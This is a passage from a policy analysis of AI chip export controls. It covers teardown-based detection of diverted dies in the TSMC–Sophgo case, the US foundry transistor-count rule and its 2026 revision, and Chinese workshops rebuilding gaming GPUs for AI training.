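A teardown also comes after production, which was the most serious limit in this case. TSMC had made between 2 million and 2.9 million Sophgo dies by the time it stopped in October 2024. If production ran evenly from January 2023, that is about 90,000 to 130,000 dies a month.

An earlier teardown might have kept many of the dies from reaching Huawei. The Chinese AI company iFlytek unveiled a server product with the 910B in August 2023. If a laboratory had opened one and identified TSMC as the manufacturer by the end of November, TSMC could have stopped 11 months sooner, when it had supplied about half the dies. This assumes that iFlytek's early machines already contained TSMC dies, which is doubtful because wafers take months to make and the first Sophgo dies may not yet have reached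 a finished product.

Regular sampling shortens the delay but does not remove it. A programme that bought 25 chips a month would have a 22 percent chance each month of drawing a false chip if 1 percent of the chips were false. On average it would wait four and a half months for the first one. At the Sophgo rate, TSMC would have made 400,000 to 600,000 more dies in that time, before the laboratory began work.

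Laboratory time is a smaller part of the delay. TechInsights identified the SMIC process in the Kirin 9030 Pro in *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro*, published on 18 December 2025. Its full account of how SMIC built the chip, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis*, followed 12 weeks later, on 13 March 2026. An authority would mostly need the quicker identification and could commission the full analysis if it planned to accuse someone.

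Inspectors could cut the delay further by working inside the fab. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests examining a sample of chips midway through production. The authority could still stop a wafer at that stage because it would not have left the building. However, the inspector would not have the name on the finished product, which was the most important evidence in the Huawei case.

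### Who could run a sampling programme

Few organisations can take apart an advanced chip and analyse it correctly. Torrance and James note that every fab has microscopes for checking its own output. Foundries and large chipmakers therefore have the equipment and the staff, but they would be checking themselves or their competitors. Universities also do this work, but Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, surveyed two decades of academic research and found the knowledge fragmented across separate communities.

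For many years, TechInsights had little serious competition among independent commercial laboratories at the most advanced nodes. SemiAnalysis opened a rival laboratory in Hillsboro, Oregon, in June 2026 after about 18 months of building, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (2026). An international body would need roughly as long to set up its own, assuming it could hire experienced people. SemiAnalysis also claims that TechInsights is for sale and has underinvested in equipment. The sale is unconfirmed, and SemiAnalysis is a competitor with an interest in making these claims, but a treaty that depended on one private laboratory would be exposed to changes in its ownership or investment.

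At around $30,000 for a leading accelerator, 299 samples would cost about $9 million before any laboratory work. The authority could reduce that work by X-raying every sample and cutting cross-sections from only one chip of each type. But this could miss a difference in origin, because two dies that look alike in an X-ray can come from different foundries, as the 910B's might have.

The law is a smaller obstacle. Torrance and James say that the US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act allows reverse engineering for teaching, analysis and evaluation, and that Japan and the European Union have similar laws.

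Governments can still obstruct the purchases. On 9 October 2025, six days after the news about the 910C, China put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List and barred it from doing business with organisations or people in China, as Bloomberg Law's *China Blacklists Researcher That Exposed Huawei Chip Secrets* (2025) reported. TechInsights still published its Mate 80 teardown that December, so the ban did not stop it from getting Huawei's phones. Accelerators would be harder to get, because Huawei sells them mainly to companies, and any Chinese company that passed one to TechInsights would now be breaking a government order. An international authority would need a treaty right to take samples from data centres, because it could not count on finding a seller.

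## The US rule that presumes advanced chips are AI chips

A teardown can expose a false declaration only after the chips have left the factory. BIS's Foundry Due Diligence Rule applies earlier, when a foundry is about to ship the dies. BIS issued the rule in January 2025, and foundries had to comply from the end of that month.

The rule covers logic chips that a foundry makes at the 16/14-nanometre node or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or packaging firm that wants to export such a chip must presume that it belongs in the upper tier of the US controls and that its designer meant it for data centres. The data-centre presumption suspends the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers sell for other uses. Unless the company can rebut the presumption, it needs the same licence as for an AI accelerator. Only foundries and packaging firms have to make the presumption,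 so it doesn't apply to a shop that exports finished phones.

In October 2023, BIS took a weaker approach, telling foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would have high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. The foundry then had to ask about the buyer and the intended use, and could go ahead if the answers satisfied it. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also reach the controlled performance, and this test missed them. Under the 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is an AI chip even if nothing about the order is suspicious, and the customer's word is not enough to overcome that presumption.

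### How a foundry can clear a chip

The simplest evidence BIS accepts is a datasheet or similar statement from an "approved" designer, one that US officials have vetted by name. The statement must give the chip's TPP and performance density and show that the chip falls outside the upper tier. The original list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Taiwan's MediaTek.

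BIS also accepts statements from designers with "authorized" status, which is temporary and covers firms that BIS has not yet vetted. An authorized designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in Country Group A:1 or A:5, two US lists of export-control partners. Neither the designer nor its parent company may be located in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The designer must also agree to let the foundry report on its orders.

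These reports are the closest existing equivalent to the declared product mix that a cap on AI chips would need. Every quarter, the foundry sends the Bureau of Industry and Security the authorized designer's name and address, a vetting form, and the product names and quantities of any chips that are in the upper tier or presumed to be. The form covers, for instance, whether a freight company is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. But foundries do not have to file the reports for approved designers, so the reports leave out Nvidia and AMD, which design most of the AI accelerators that companies can buy.

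Under the 2025 rule, a designer with neither status could still clear a chip if the finished package contained fewer than 30 billion transistors across all its advanced logic dies, not counting memory. This was the only option for Chinese firms, which cannot obtain either status. Either the foundry or one of 24 approved packaging firms had to package the chip and attest to the count. If the foundry did it, the packaging had to take place outside Macau and the embargoed countries.

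Before 2027, the rule's limit is 30 billion transistors, with or without HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, presumably because BIS expected ordinary chips to gain transistors with each generation.

The published text contains two apparent drafting errors. It gives no higher limit for 2028, so read literally, the limit for a package without HBM drops from 35 billion back to 30 billion that year before rising to 40 billion. BIS may have meant the 35 billion limit to carry over, but a foundry could not count on that. Under another paragraph, foundries must presume that a chip is an AI chip if its count is below the limit. The explanatory part of the rule gives the reverse, which must be what BIS intended.

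### Estimating the count

The foundry can estimate the count without looking at the design:

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the node × die area

The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre. Real chips are usually less tightly packed, so an estimate based on this density tends to be too high. If the estimate is below the limit, the foundry doesn't need to check further. In close cases, it can run standard verification software on the design file to get a more accurate figure.

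Foundries know their own densities, but outsiders have to rely on estimates. The table uses common estimates for TSMC's processes to calculate the largest total area of logic dies that would pass.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Area for 30 billion | Area for 35 billion | Area for 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
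| 5 nm | 138 | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |
| 3 nm | 197 | 152 mm² | 178 mm² | 203 mm² |

At 16 nanometres, even the largest die the printing machines can make, about 858 mm², would have only about 25 billion transistors by this method, so a package with a single 16-nanometre die always passes. At 3 nanometres, a die not much larger than a phone processor could fail.

The method used to count transistors can determine whether a chip passes. The graphics chip in Nvidia's RTX 5070 measures 263 mm² on a 5-nanometre-class process, which gives an estimate of 36 billion transistors, while Nvidia's own figure is 31.1 billion. In 2027 the chip would exceed the 35 billion limit if its transistors were estimated from its area, but not if they were counted from its design file. Nvidia can avoid this problem by providing a datasheet, but a small designer without either status might have to let the foundry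 analyse its file.

### Four chips under the 2025 rule

Apple's A17 Pro, the phone processor from the first section, easily overcomes the presumption. Apple is an approved designer and can attest to a TPP of about 350. The chip's transistor count, which Apple puts at 19 billion, would also clear it.

Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone processor announced in 2025, is a better test of the count because its designer is Chinese. Xiaomi also reports 19 billion transistors for it. The chip measures 109 mm² on a TSMC 3-nanometre process, so the area method gives about 21 billion. Under the 2025 rule, it needed no licence as an AI chip if TSMC or an approved firm packaged it.

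The graphics chip in Nvidia's RTX 5080 has 45.6 billion transistors on 378 mm², which exceeds every limit in the rule, including the 40 billion for 2029. Its TPP is about 3,600 and its performance density about 9.5, so it would be in the upper tier if Nvidia sold it for data centres. Nvidia sells it for gaming, so the controls don't cover it, and as an approved designer Nvidia can tell the foundry this. So for graphics chips, the result still depends on the chip's purpose, which the foundry learns from the designer.

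The die that TSMC made for Sophgo measured about 666 mm² on a 7-nanometre process. The area method gives about 61 billion transistors, twice the limit of 30 billion. Huawei has not published a count, but Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 accelerator has 54.2 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, the Sophgo die would have about 44 billion. Its density would have to be about a third lower than the A100's for the count to fall below 30 billion.

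| Chip | Designer's status | Estimate from area | Published count | Result under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Approved | 20 billion | 19 billion | Cleared by datasheet or count |
| Xiaomi XRING O1 | Neither | 21 billion | 19 billion | Cleared by count if a trusted firm packages it |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 | Approved | 52 billion | 45.6 billion | Cleared by datasheet only |
| Sophgo's die | Neither | 61 billion | None | Presumed to be an AI chip |

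If this rule had been in force in 2023, TSMC would have needed a licence for Sophgo's order, whatever Sophgo said about the chip's speed or buyer. That is a clear improvement on the rules at the time, which left TSMC to judge whether to believe its customer.

The improvement depends on Sophgo being openly Chinese. If Huawei had used a front company in Taiwan or Europe with hidden owners, that company could itself have qualified as an authorized designer and vouched for a false TPP. The foundry would then have had to catch the lie with the vetting form. The die size would still have been on record, but the rule would not have required anyone to act on it.

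### Why BIS counted transistors

The rule uses a chip's node and transistor count, which companies can check without relying on the customer. BIS could have asked foundries to judge what each chip was for, but that depends mainly on the plans of the designer and the buyer. Two foundries that should agree on a graphics chip's area could reasonably disagree about its purpose.

A fixed number also protects an honest foundry. If a chip has 20 billion transistors and an approved firm packaged it, the foundry does not have to defend its judgement to an investigator years later. The count removes the presumption but does not prove that the chip is uncontrolled, so the foundry still has to act on other warning signs.

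The transistor count cannot distinguish small accelerators from phone processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered a chip below the limits "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but there was already a counterexample. The first chip from Groq, an American maker of AI accelerators, has 26.8 billion transistors and no HBM. Groq advertised 750 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which is a TPP of 6,000. That puts the chip well inside the upper tier, even though it is made on a 14-nanometre process that was already old when Groq launched it.

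Nvidia's H100 shows how far the ranges overlap. It has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,800, or nearly 200 TPP per billion transistors, compared with about 18 for the A17 Pro. An accelerator as efficient as the H100 would need only about 24 billion transistors to reach a TPP of 4,800, and about 8 billion to reach 1,600. A TPP of 1,600 is enough for the upper tier if the chip is as dense as the H100 and its maker sells it for data centres. Smaller accelerators are probably somewhat less efficient, because some parts of a chip do not shrink in proportion.

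Lowering the limit would not solve this problem. A limit of 8 billion transistors would stop most small accelerators, but it would also stop every recent high-end phone processor. TPP per transistor would separate accelerators from phone processors much better, but the foundry has to get the TPP from the designer.

### The doubt after May 2025

The foundry rule was tied to the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the same week of January 2025 and which required a licence to send upper-tier chips anywhere in the world. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a replacement took about eighteen months.

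This left it unclear how much of the foundry rule still worked. Presuming that a chip is an AI chip has an effect only if AI chips need a licence for that shipment, and many dies go only from a foundry in Taiwan to a packaging firm in Taiwan. For Chinese companies, a requirement from October 2023 still applied, because it covered chips sent to other countries for firms headquartered in China. For designers from most other places, the presumption may have had no effect without the worldwide requirement.

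The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still treated the foundry rule as in force in April 2026. From 13 April, only firms that had applied for approval were due to keep authorized status, and only for 180 days. A few days before that date, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to 31 December 2026. A firm that applies on the last day would therefore keep its status until the end of June 2027. BIS estimated that the extension would lead to 20 more approved designers, which suggests that companies were still applying.

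In August 2026, John Moolenaar kept up the pressure from Congress with a letter about the Sophgo diversion. BIS filed its new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The rule restricted data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies and formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It kept the presumption for foundries but removed some of the ways to rebut it. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

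### Who can no longer use the technical checks

Accounts of the new rule differ on who is affected. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the narrowest description, limiting the change to chip designers located in destinations where advanced AI chips require a licence. Morrison Foerster adds that the location of a designer's ultimate parent can also count, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the change by ordering through a subsidiary in Taiwan.

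The licence requirement covers many countries besides China. The rule restored it for countries in US country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (D:5 covers countries under arms embargoes). It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points for diverted chips. A Singapore start-up that designs television chips could therefore lose the transistor-count route even if the US government has not accused it of wrongdoing.

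According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, a foundry or packaging firm now needs a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight's main example of a country outside the groups whose designers can be authorized is Israel. The law firm expects Israeli designers to face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

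Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* gives the broadest account of the rule. It says that anyone designing a chip at 16 nanometres or below must now get documents from an approved designer, and that having fewer than 30 billion transistors and no HBM is no longer enough. This probably overstates the rule, because the BIS summary limits the change by location and authorized designers can still vouch for their own chips. The article may be treating the requirement for designers who are neither approved nor authorized as if it applied to everyone.

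These accounts agree on how the rule treats Chinese designers. According to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*, TSMC could previously check the computing power and other characteristics of certain Chinese designs itself, but it can no longer rely on that check for affected Chinese customers. The report adds that the US list of approved designers includes no company from mainland China. Xiaomi's phone processor, which has 19 billion transistors, now needs a licence, as did Sophgo's die, which had more than twice as many.

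### Phone and car chips on hold

The rule immediately led TSMC and Samsung to tell Chinese customers that they would pause some deliveries while they applied for US licences, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*, which relays the *Financial Times*. They notified consumer-electronics companies as well as makers of AI chips. Samsung's Chinese customers include Baidu's AI chip unit and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but the report did not establish that Samsung had stopped shipments to either.

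TSMC makes phone processors for the Chinese brands Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. An industry insider told the *Financial Times* that the US would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the process could delay production considerably. A phone maker that waits several months for a processor may miss most of the season it designed the phone for.

Some customers outside China also had to wait for TSMC's compliance checks. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule affected chips for phones, autonomous driving and other consumer products, and expected it to hurt start-ups in many Asian countries. Tom's Hardware points out that the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are about ten years old and that televisions and cars use chips made on them.

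These reports rely on unnamed sources, and none gives the number of wafers on hold. TSMC told Reuters only that it would comply with the new regulations as applicable. The reports are still plausible, because a foundry facing a possible $1 billion penalty over one customer has a strong reason to put wafers on hold while it checks.

TSMC's guidance now also calls for checks on a customer's operating locations, parent companies, major shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-East Asia. They address a weakness in the 2025 rule that a foreign front company could have exploited, without holding back every small chip.

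### Fewer false declarations or more lawful chips

The November rule adds little protection against another case like Sophgo's, because a die of that size already failed the count. Its main benefit is stopping accelerators small enough to pass. Some evidence suggests that Chinese firms were ordering such chips. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November, although Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

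If those designers relied on the transistor count, their packages could have had up to 330 mm² of logic by the area method. If the foundry counted from the design file and the designers packed transistors as densely as Nvidia did in the A100, the maximum would have been about 457 mm². That is the size of the compute die in the original Ascend 910, which Huawei advertised with a TPP of 5,120. BIS therefore had good reason to worry that relying on the count could let through a chip with serious AI performance.

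The rule mainly burdens trade in chips that nobody would use to train a large model. A phone processor with a TPP of 350 is far below the control thresholds, yet it now waits in the same queue as an accelerator. A licence officer can quickly see that such a chip is harmless, so the harm depends on how fast BIS processes applications. If most phone and car chips get a licence within a few weeks, closing the gap is worth the delay. If they take many months, BIS will have stopped a large trade in harmless chips to catch a much smaller number of accelerators.

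BIS could reduce that burden while keeping most of the benefit. For example, it could let foundries ship a phone processor once an approved packaging firm, which already has the finished chip for testing, has measured its speed. A measurement would not catch a chip that its designer had deliberately slowed down and could speed up later, but it would clear most ordinary products without relying on a Chinese company's datasheet.

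The rule may also reduce what the US government can see, because Chinese designers that lose access to TSMC will try to move their orders to SMIC, which does not report its customers to BIS. SMIC has little spare capacity, so many of these designers will have to wait or use older processes, and this delay is a large part of what the US government wants. But the accelerators that SMIC does make for them will be missing from the foundry reports BIS receives.

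## Gaming graphics cards used to train AI models

The foundry rule clears a large graphics chip as a gaming product if an approved designer such as Nvidia vouches for it. Even if the designer is telling the truth, the chip can end up in an AI server. The best-documented example is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card released in October 2022. Nvidia advertised it to gamers, but Chinese workshops have since rebuilt thousands of the cards for AI work. A fab that declared the card's chip as a consumer graphics processor would have been correct.

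### How the RTX 4090 came under control

The US distinction between chips "designed or marketed" for data centres and all others dates from October 2023, when BIS wanted to lower the TPP threshold for its controls from 4,800 to 1,600. Applying the lower threshold to all chips would have covered ordinary gaming chips, which BIS did not want to control, according to CSET. BIS therefore kept the 4,800 threshold for chips not meant for data centres. To classify a chip, officials and lawyers check whether it has data-centre features, such as a socket for high-speed links, and how its maker describes it in press releases and datasheets.

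Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 330 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives the card a total processing performance (TPP) of about 5,300, which exceeded the limit for consumer chips by a tenth.

It was still controlled less strictly than the H100. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing for consumer-grade chips with AI capabilities and some slower data-centre chips. Exporters must notify BIS before sending such a chip to China, and BIS then has 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

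Press reports differed on whether the rule covered the RTX 4090. Nvidia had named the card among the affected products, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips Products* (2023). On 23 October the government brought part of the rule into force early, and the list that Nvidia then gave investors left the card out, which led to reports of a reprieve such as TechSpot's *Nvidia RTX 4090 looks to have escaped China ban*. But the early start applied only to data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The controls on the RTX 4090 began on 17 November, as BIS had planned.

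Other reports made the controls sound broader than they were. According to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Govt Restricts Shipments of GeForce RTX 4090 to China, Other Countries*, Nvidia would need a licence to ship the card to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as well as China. On CSET's reading, a buyer in Vietnam needed neither a licence nor a notification, even if it was a subsidiary of the Chinese company Baidu. The Bureau of Industry and Security soon required a notification for any buyer with a Chinese parent company, wherever the buyer is, in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) and an April 2024 correction, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*.

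The notification works better for companies than for gamers, because BIS allows only one end user per notification and does not accept a distributor as a party to it. Gaming cards normally reach their owners through distributors and shops, so the exception was of little use for retail sales in China. Nvidia released a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, for that market. Cards already in China could still change hands, because the exception covers transfers within a country without notification. The exception does not cover military users or sales that need a licence for other reasons, such as many to firms on the Entity List.

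### One die for gaming and data-centre cards

The RTX 4090 uses Nvidia's AD102 chip, which also goes into the L40 and L40S data-centre cards (JW Insights 2023, relaying a Tom's Hardware report). TSMC prints the same pattern for all of them, and Nvidia can decide after the wafers are finished which dies go into which card. A foundry could therefore declare exactly how many AD102 dies it made and still not know how many would go to gamers.

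An AD102 die measures 609 mm², so about 89 fit on a wafer by the formula in the first section. If every die went into an RTX 4090, the chips from one wafer would total about 470,000 TPP, nearly half as much as those from a wafer of H100s. Reaching the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP would take 26 such wafers, compared with about twelve wafers of H100s.

### What a gaming card lacks

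The table compares two gaming cards with Nvidia data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) of the same generations. The figures come from Nvidia's specifications, and the TPP values are calculated from them.

| | RTX 4090 | H100 | RTX 5090 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Gaming | Data centre | Gaming | Data centre |
| TPP | 5,300 | 15,800 | 6,700 | 36,000 |
| Memory (GB) | 24 | 80 | 32 | 192 |
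| Memory bandwidth (GB a second) | 1,008 | 3,350 | 1,792 | 8,000 |
| Fastest link to other chips, both directions (GB a second) | 64 | 900 | 128 | 1,800 |

The largest difference is in link speed, where data-centre GPUs are 14 times faster in both generations. They exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between chips. The RTX 4090 and 5090 have no NVLink and use PCIe, the slot that connects a card to the rest of the computer. Nvidia's previous top gaming card, the RTX 3090, had an NVLink connector, but few gamers missed the connector because a game runs on one card.

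The gap between gaming and data-centre chips has widened in both arithmetic and memory. The H100 has three times the TPP of the RTX 4090, while the B200 has more than five times that of the RTX 5090. The H100 has about three times the memory of the RTX 4090, and the B200 has six times that of the RTX 5090. Nvidia's newest data-centre chips are faster than the B200, so the current gap is larger.

### What small memory and slow links cost in training

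A model with a trillion parameters (the stored values that training adjusts, also called weights) takes up 2,000 GB at two bytes per parameter. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so a developer would need 84 of them just to hold the weights.

Training takes much more memory. For every parameter, the usual method stores a two-byte working value, a two-byte correction, a more precise four-byte copy of the value, and two four-byte running averages of past corrections. That adds up to 16 bytes per parameter, or 16,000 GB for the whole model.

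| Card | Cards to hold the weights | Cards to hold everything listed above |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (24 GB) | 84 | 667 |
| RTX 4090 rebuilt with 48 GB | 42 | 334 |
| RTX 5090 (32 GB) | 63 | 500 |
| H100 (80 GB) | 25 | 200 |
| B200 (192 GB) | 11 | 84 |

These figures are minimums because they leave out the intermediate results of each calculation. Developers can save memory by storing some values at lower precision or by moving them to the computer's main memory, but moving them slows training.

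When training is spread over many cards, the speed of the links between them matters. Suppose a developer trains a model with a billion parameters, small enough to fit on one RTX 4090, and gives each card a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. After each step, the cards have to average their corrections to the parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each card's corrections come to 2 GB, and in the standard method every card sends about twice that. Sending it takes an eighth of a second over PCIe and less than a hundredth of a second over the H100's NVLink.

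Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word fragment. If the RTX 4090 runs at 40 percent of its peak speed, it needs a little under a fifth of a second for 4,000 fragments. Exchanging data between cards would add about 70 percent to the time for each step, compared with about 15 percent on an H100. A developer can reduce this delay by giving each card more text per step or by sending data while the card computes, so the slow links hinder training but don't prevent it.

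### The IAPS forecast

The most detailed study of this route is *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank. IAPS researchers reviewed the technical literature, interviewed experts in distributed computing, and simulated how many gaming cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035.

IAPS ran three scenarios. In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS thought this likely if US controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeeded and US policy on consumer cards stayed the same. The massive-investment scenario assumes much more money and continued broad access to the market. IAPS used it as an upper bound but called it implausible because BIS would probably react. In the third scenario, better enforcement reduces legal access and pushes buyers towards smuggling.

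A well-resourced effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better enforcement would cut the number to roughly a third. Even then, IAPS expected the stockpile to have at most about a fifth of the computing power of the AI chips China would make for itself.

According to the forecast, high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. Launch prices roughly support this. The RTX 4090 cost $1,600, or about 30 cents per unit of TPP, while an H100 at $30,000 cost about $1.90. Electricity reduces this advantage only slightly. Three RTX 4090s draw about 650 watts more than one H100, which costs around $570 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, but they are about $25,000 cheaper to buy. The buyer also has to pay for extra servers and for engineers to make the cards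 work together.

IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times faster than consumer cards in 2025 and about five times faster in 2035. IAPS expected that the stockpile could be used to replicate OpenAI's GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as it expected GPT-5 to use.

The GPT-4 claim holds up in a rough calculation. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If 100,000 RTX 4090s ran at only 20 percent of their peak, they would do 6.6 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and finish in about five weeks. The GPT-5 claim is harder to test because OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model.

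### What has changed since the forecast

No one has published a count of the gaming cards in Chinese data centres, so the stockpile forecast cannot be checked directly. However, IAPS wrote that Chinese interest in gaming cards would depend largely on the alternatives, and buyers now have more of them.

In January 2026 the US government opened a legal route for exporting Nvidia's H200 to China, capped at half the number sold in the United States, according to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that the cap would allow up to about 890,000 H200s and similar AMD chips. If all of them were H200s, they would have as much TPP as 2.7 million RTX 4090s, with far better memory and chip-to-chip links. Actual deliveries may be much lower.

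Smuggling has also supplied better chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. In TPP, 660,000 H100s equal about 2 million RTX 4090s. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit networks, described restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China through universities and South-East Asia.

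A Chinese developer that can get H200s or Huawei's Ascend chips has little reason to collect thousands of gaming cards. Small firms and laboratories may still want the gaming cards, because large companies are likely to get the better chips first.

The technical gap may also be growing faster than IAPS expected. The newer pair of products in the table already differs in TPP by more than the factor of five that IAPS forecast for 2035. The comparison is loose, since IAPS forecast training speed rather than TPP, and a stockpile would hold several generations of cards.

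### Workshops that rebuild gaming cards

A standard RTX 4090 is a poor fit for a server because its cooler is about as thick as three ordinary cards and blows much of the hot air back into the case. Chinese workshops move the chip and memory to a new, slimmer board with a blower, a fan that pushes the air out of one end. According to Tom's Hardware's *Desperate Chinese factories repurpose last-gen RTX 3090 GPUs into AI accelerators*, the smaller cooler allows more cards in each server.

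Managers at one factory told the *Financial Times* that they rebuilt more than 4,000 cards in December 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. They said their main customers were public enterprises and small AI laboratories that had not stockpiled data-centre chips before the October controls. The managers are the only source for the number, but it is plausible for a line that solders chips mechanically.

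In TPP, 4,000 RTX 4090s match about 1,300 H100s. Running at 20 percent of peak performance, they would need more than two years to repeat GPT-4's training, but they could train much smaller models in weeks or run trained ones for thousands of users. These uses fit the buyers the managers described, and IAPS also concluded that Chinese users were using gaming cards for small or moderate AI tasks.

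Some workshops also double the RTX 4090's memory to 48 GB by using a board with memory chips on both sides. According to WhatPSU's *How Chinese Workshops Are Transforming GeForce RTX 4090 GPUs for AI Applications*, the parts cost about $430 before shipping. This is only a rough guide, because WhatPSU is a hardware website that gives no clear sources for the figure. The bandwidth stays the same because the GPU reads its memory through the same connections. The rebuilt card can therefore hold a larger model but takes twice as long to read all of its memory.

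The workshops also use the older RTX 3090, which has the same 24 GB of memory as the RTX 4090. Its TPP is about 2,300, well below the limit for a consumer chip, although Tom's Hardware described the card as banned from export to China. A seller could probably ship it without notifying BIS unless the buyer was under other restrictions.

Workshops had moved on to the RTX 5090 by 2025. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a line that moves the chips to server boards and then tests each card for 24 hours. The evidence is a video on the Chinese site Bilibili, according to TechRadar's *Watch how Chinese are converting thousands of GeForce RTX 5090 cards*. The video is good evidence that the line exists, but not of how many cards it produces or who uses them. Wccftech's *A Huge Inventory of GeForce RTX 5090 Are Getting Turned Into AI* notes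 that the supply of these cards in China seemed unaffected by the controls. Since the RTX 5090's TPP of 6,700 is well over the limit, many of them probably entered China without a notification to BIS.

Nvidia reportedly moved a large stock of RTX 4090s and AD102 chips to China before the controls began. TechPowerUp suggested that this contributed to a worldwide shortage and prices of up to $2,000.

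A teardown would not expose a false declaration in any of these cases. A laboratory that opened a rebuilt card would find a TSMC die of Nvidia's design, as TSMC and Nvidia had declared. The card's use changed after the sale, in a workshop that did not have to file a declaration.

### Training runs on consumer cards

Public evidence of large training runs on gaming cards is much more limited. The clearest successes are in fine-tuning, which means adjusting a model that someone else has already trained. In 2024 the US laboratory Answer.AI released software for fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on two 24 GB gaming cards. The software stored the original weights at half a byte each, 35 GB in total, and trained only a small set of added values.

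Training from scratch on scattered consumer cards has remained small in scale. In 2025 the start-up Pluralis Research let volunteers with cards of at least 16 GB of memory join a training run for a model with 7.5 billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, that model needs 120 GB, which eight such cards could hold. A trillion-parameter model is more than 130 times larger.

Volunteers also have to exchange corrections over the internet. In the earlier example of a billion-parameter model, each card would compute for less than a fifth of a second, then take 32 seconds to send its 4 GB over a connection of one gigabit a second. The organisers of such runs therefore let each participant work alone for many steps between exchanges, and compress the data being sent.

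These methods have worked for larger models, but mostly on data-centre GPUs. The US start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents in late 2024. In 2026 another group trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on contributors' machines with eight data-centre GPUs each. Slow links are becoming less of an obstacle for gaming cards, so the main remaining reasons to prefer data-centre GPUs are memory and arithmetic speed.

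### Policies for consumer cards and their costs

Nvidia already forbids most data-centre use of its gaming cards in the licence for their drivers, the software that lets a computer use them. This doesn't affect gamers, but Nvidia would struggle to enforce a contract against a workshop in China. IAPS also suggested that makers void the warranty and refuse support for cards in data centres, which would matter little to a buyer whose card a workshop has already altered. Nvidia could instead write drivers that slow down AI work, but students, game studios and hobbyists would lose a use they paid for, and Nvidia would lose some of the programmers who learn its software on gaming cards. Nvidia's earlier attempt to limit cryptocurrency mining in this way failed.

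A limit on memory would hurt fewer people. Most current games run well with 16 GB, and an AI developer with 16 GB cards would need 1,000 of them to hold everything a trillion-parameter training run keeps in memory. The limit would hurt Nvidia, which charges more for cards with large memories, and people who edit film, render 3D scenes or run AI models at home. It would have to be built into the chip, because workshops can solder on more memory for a few hundred dollars.

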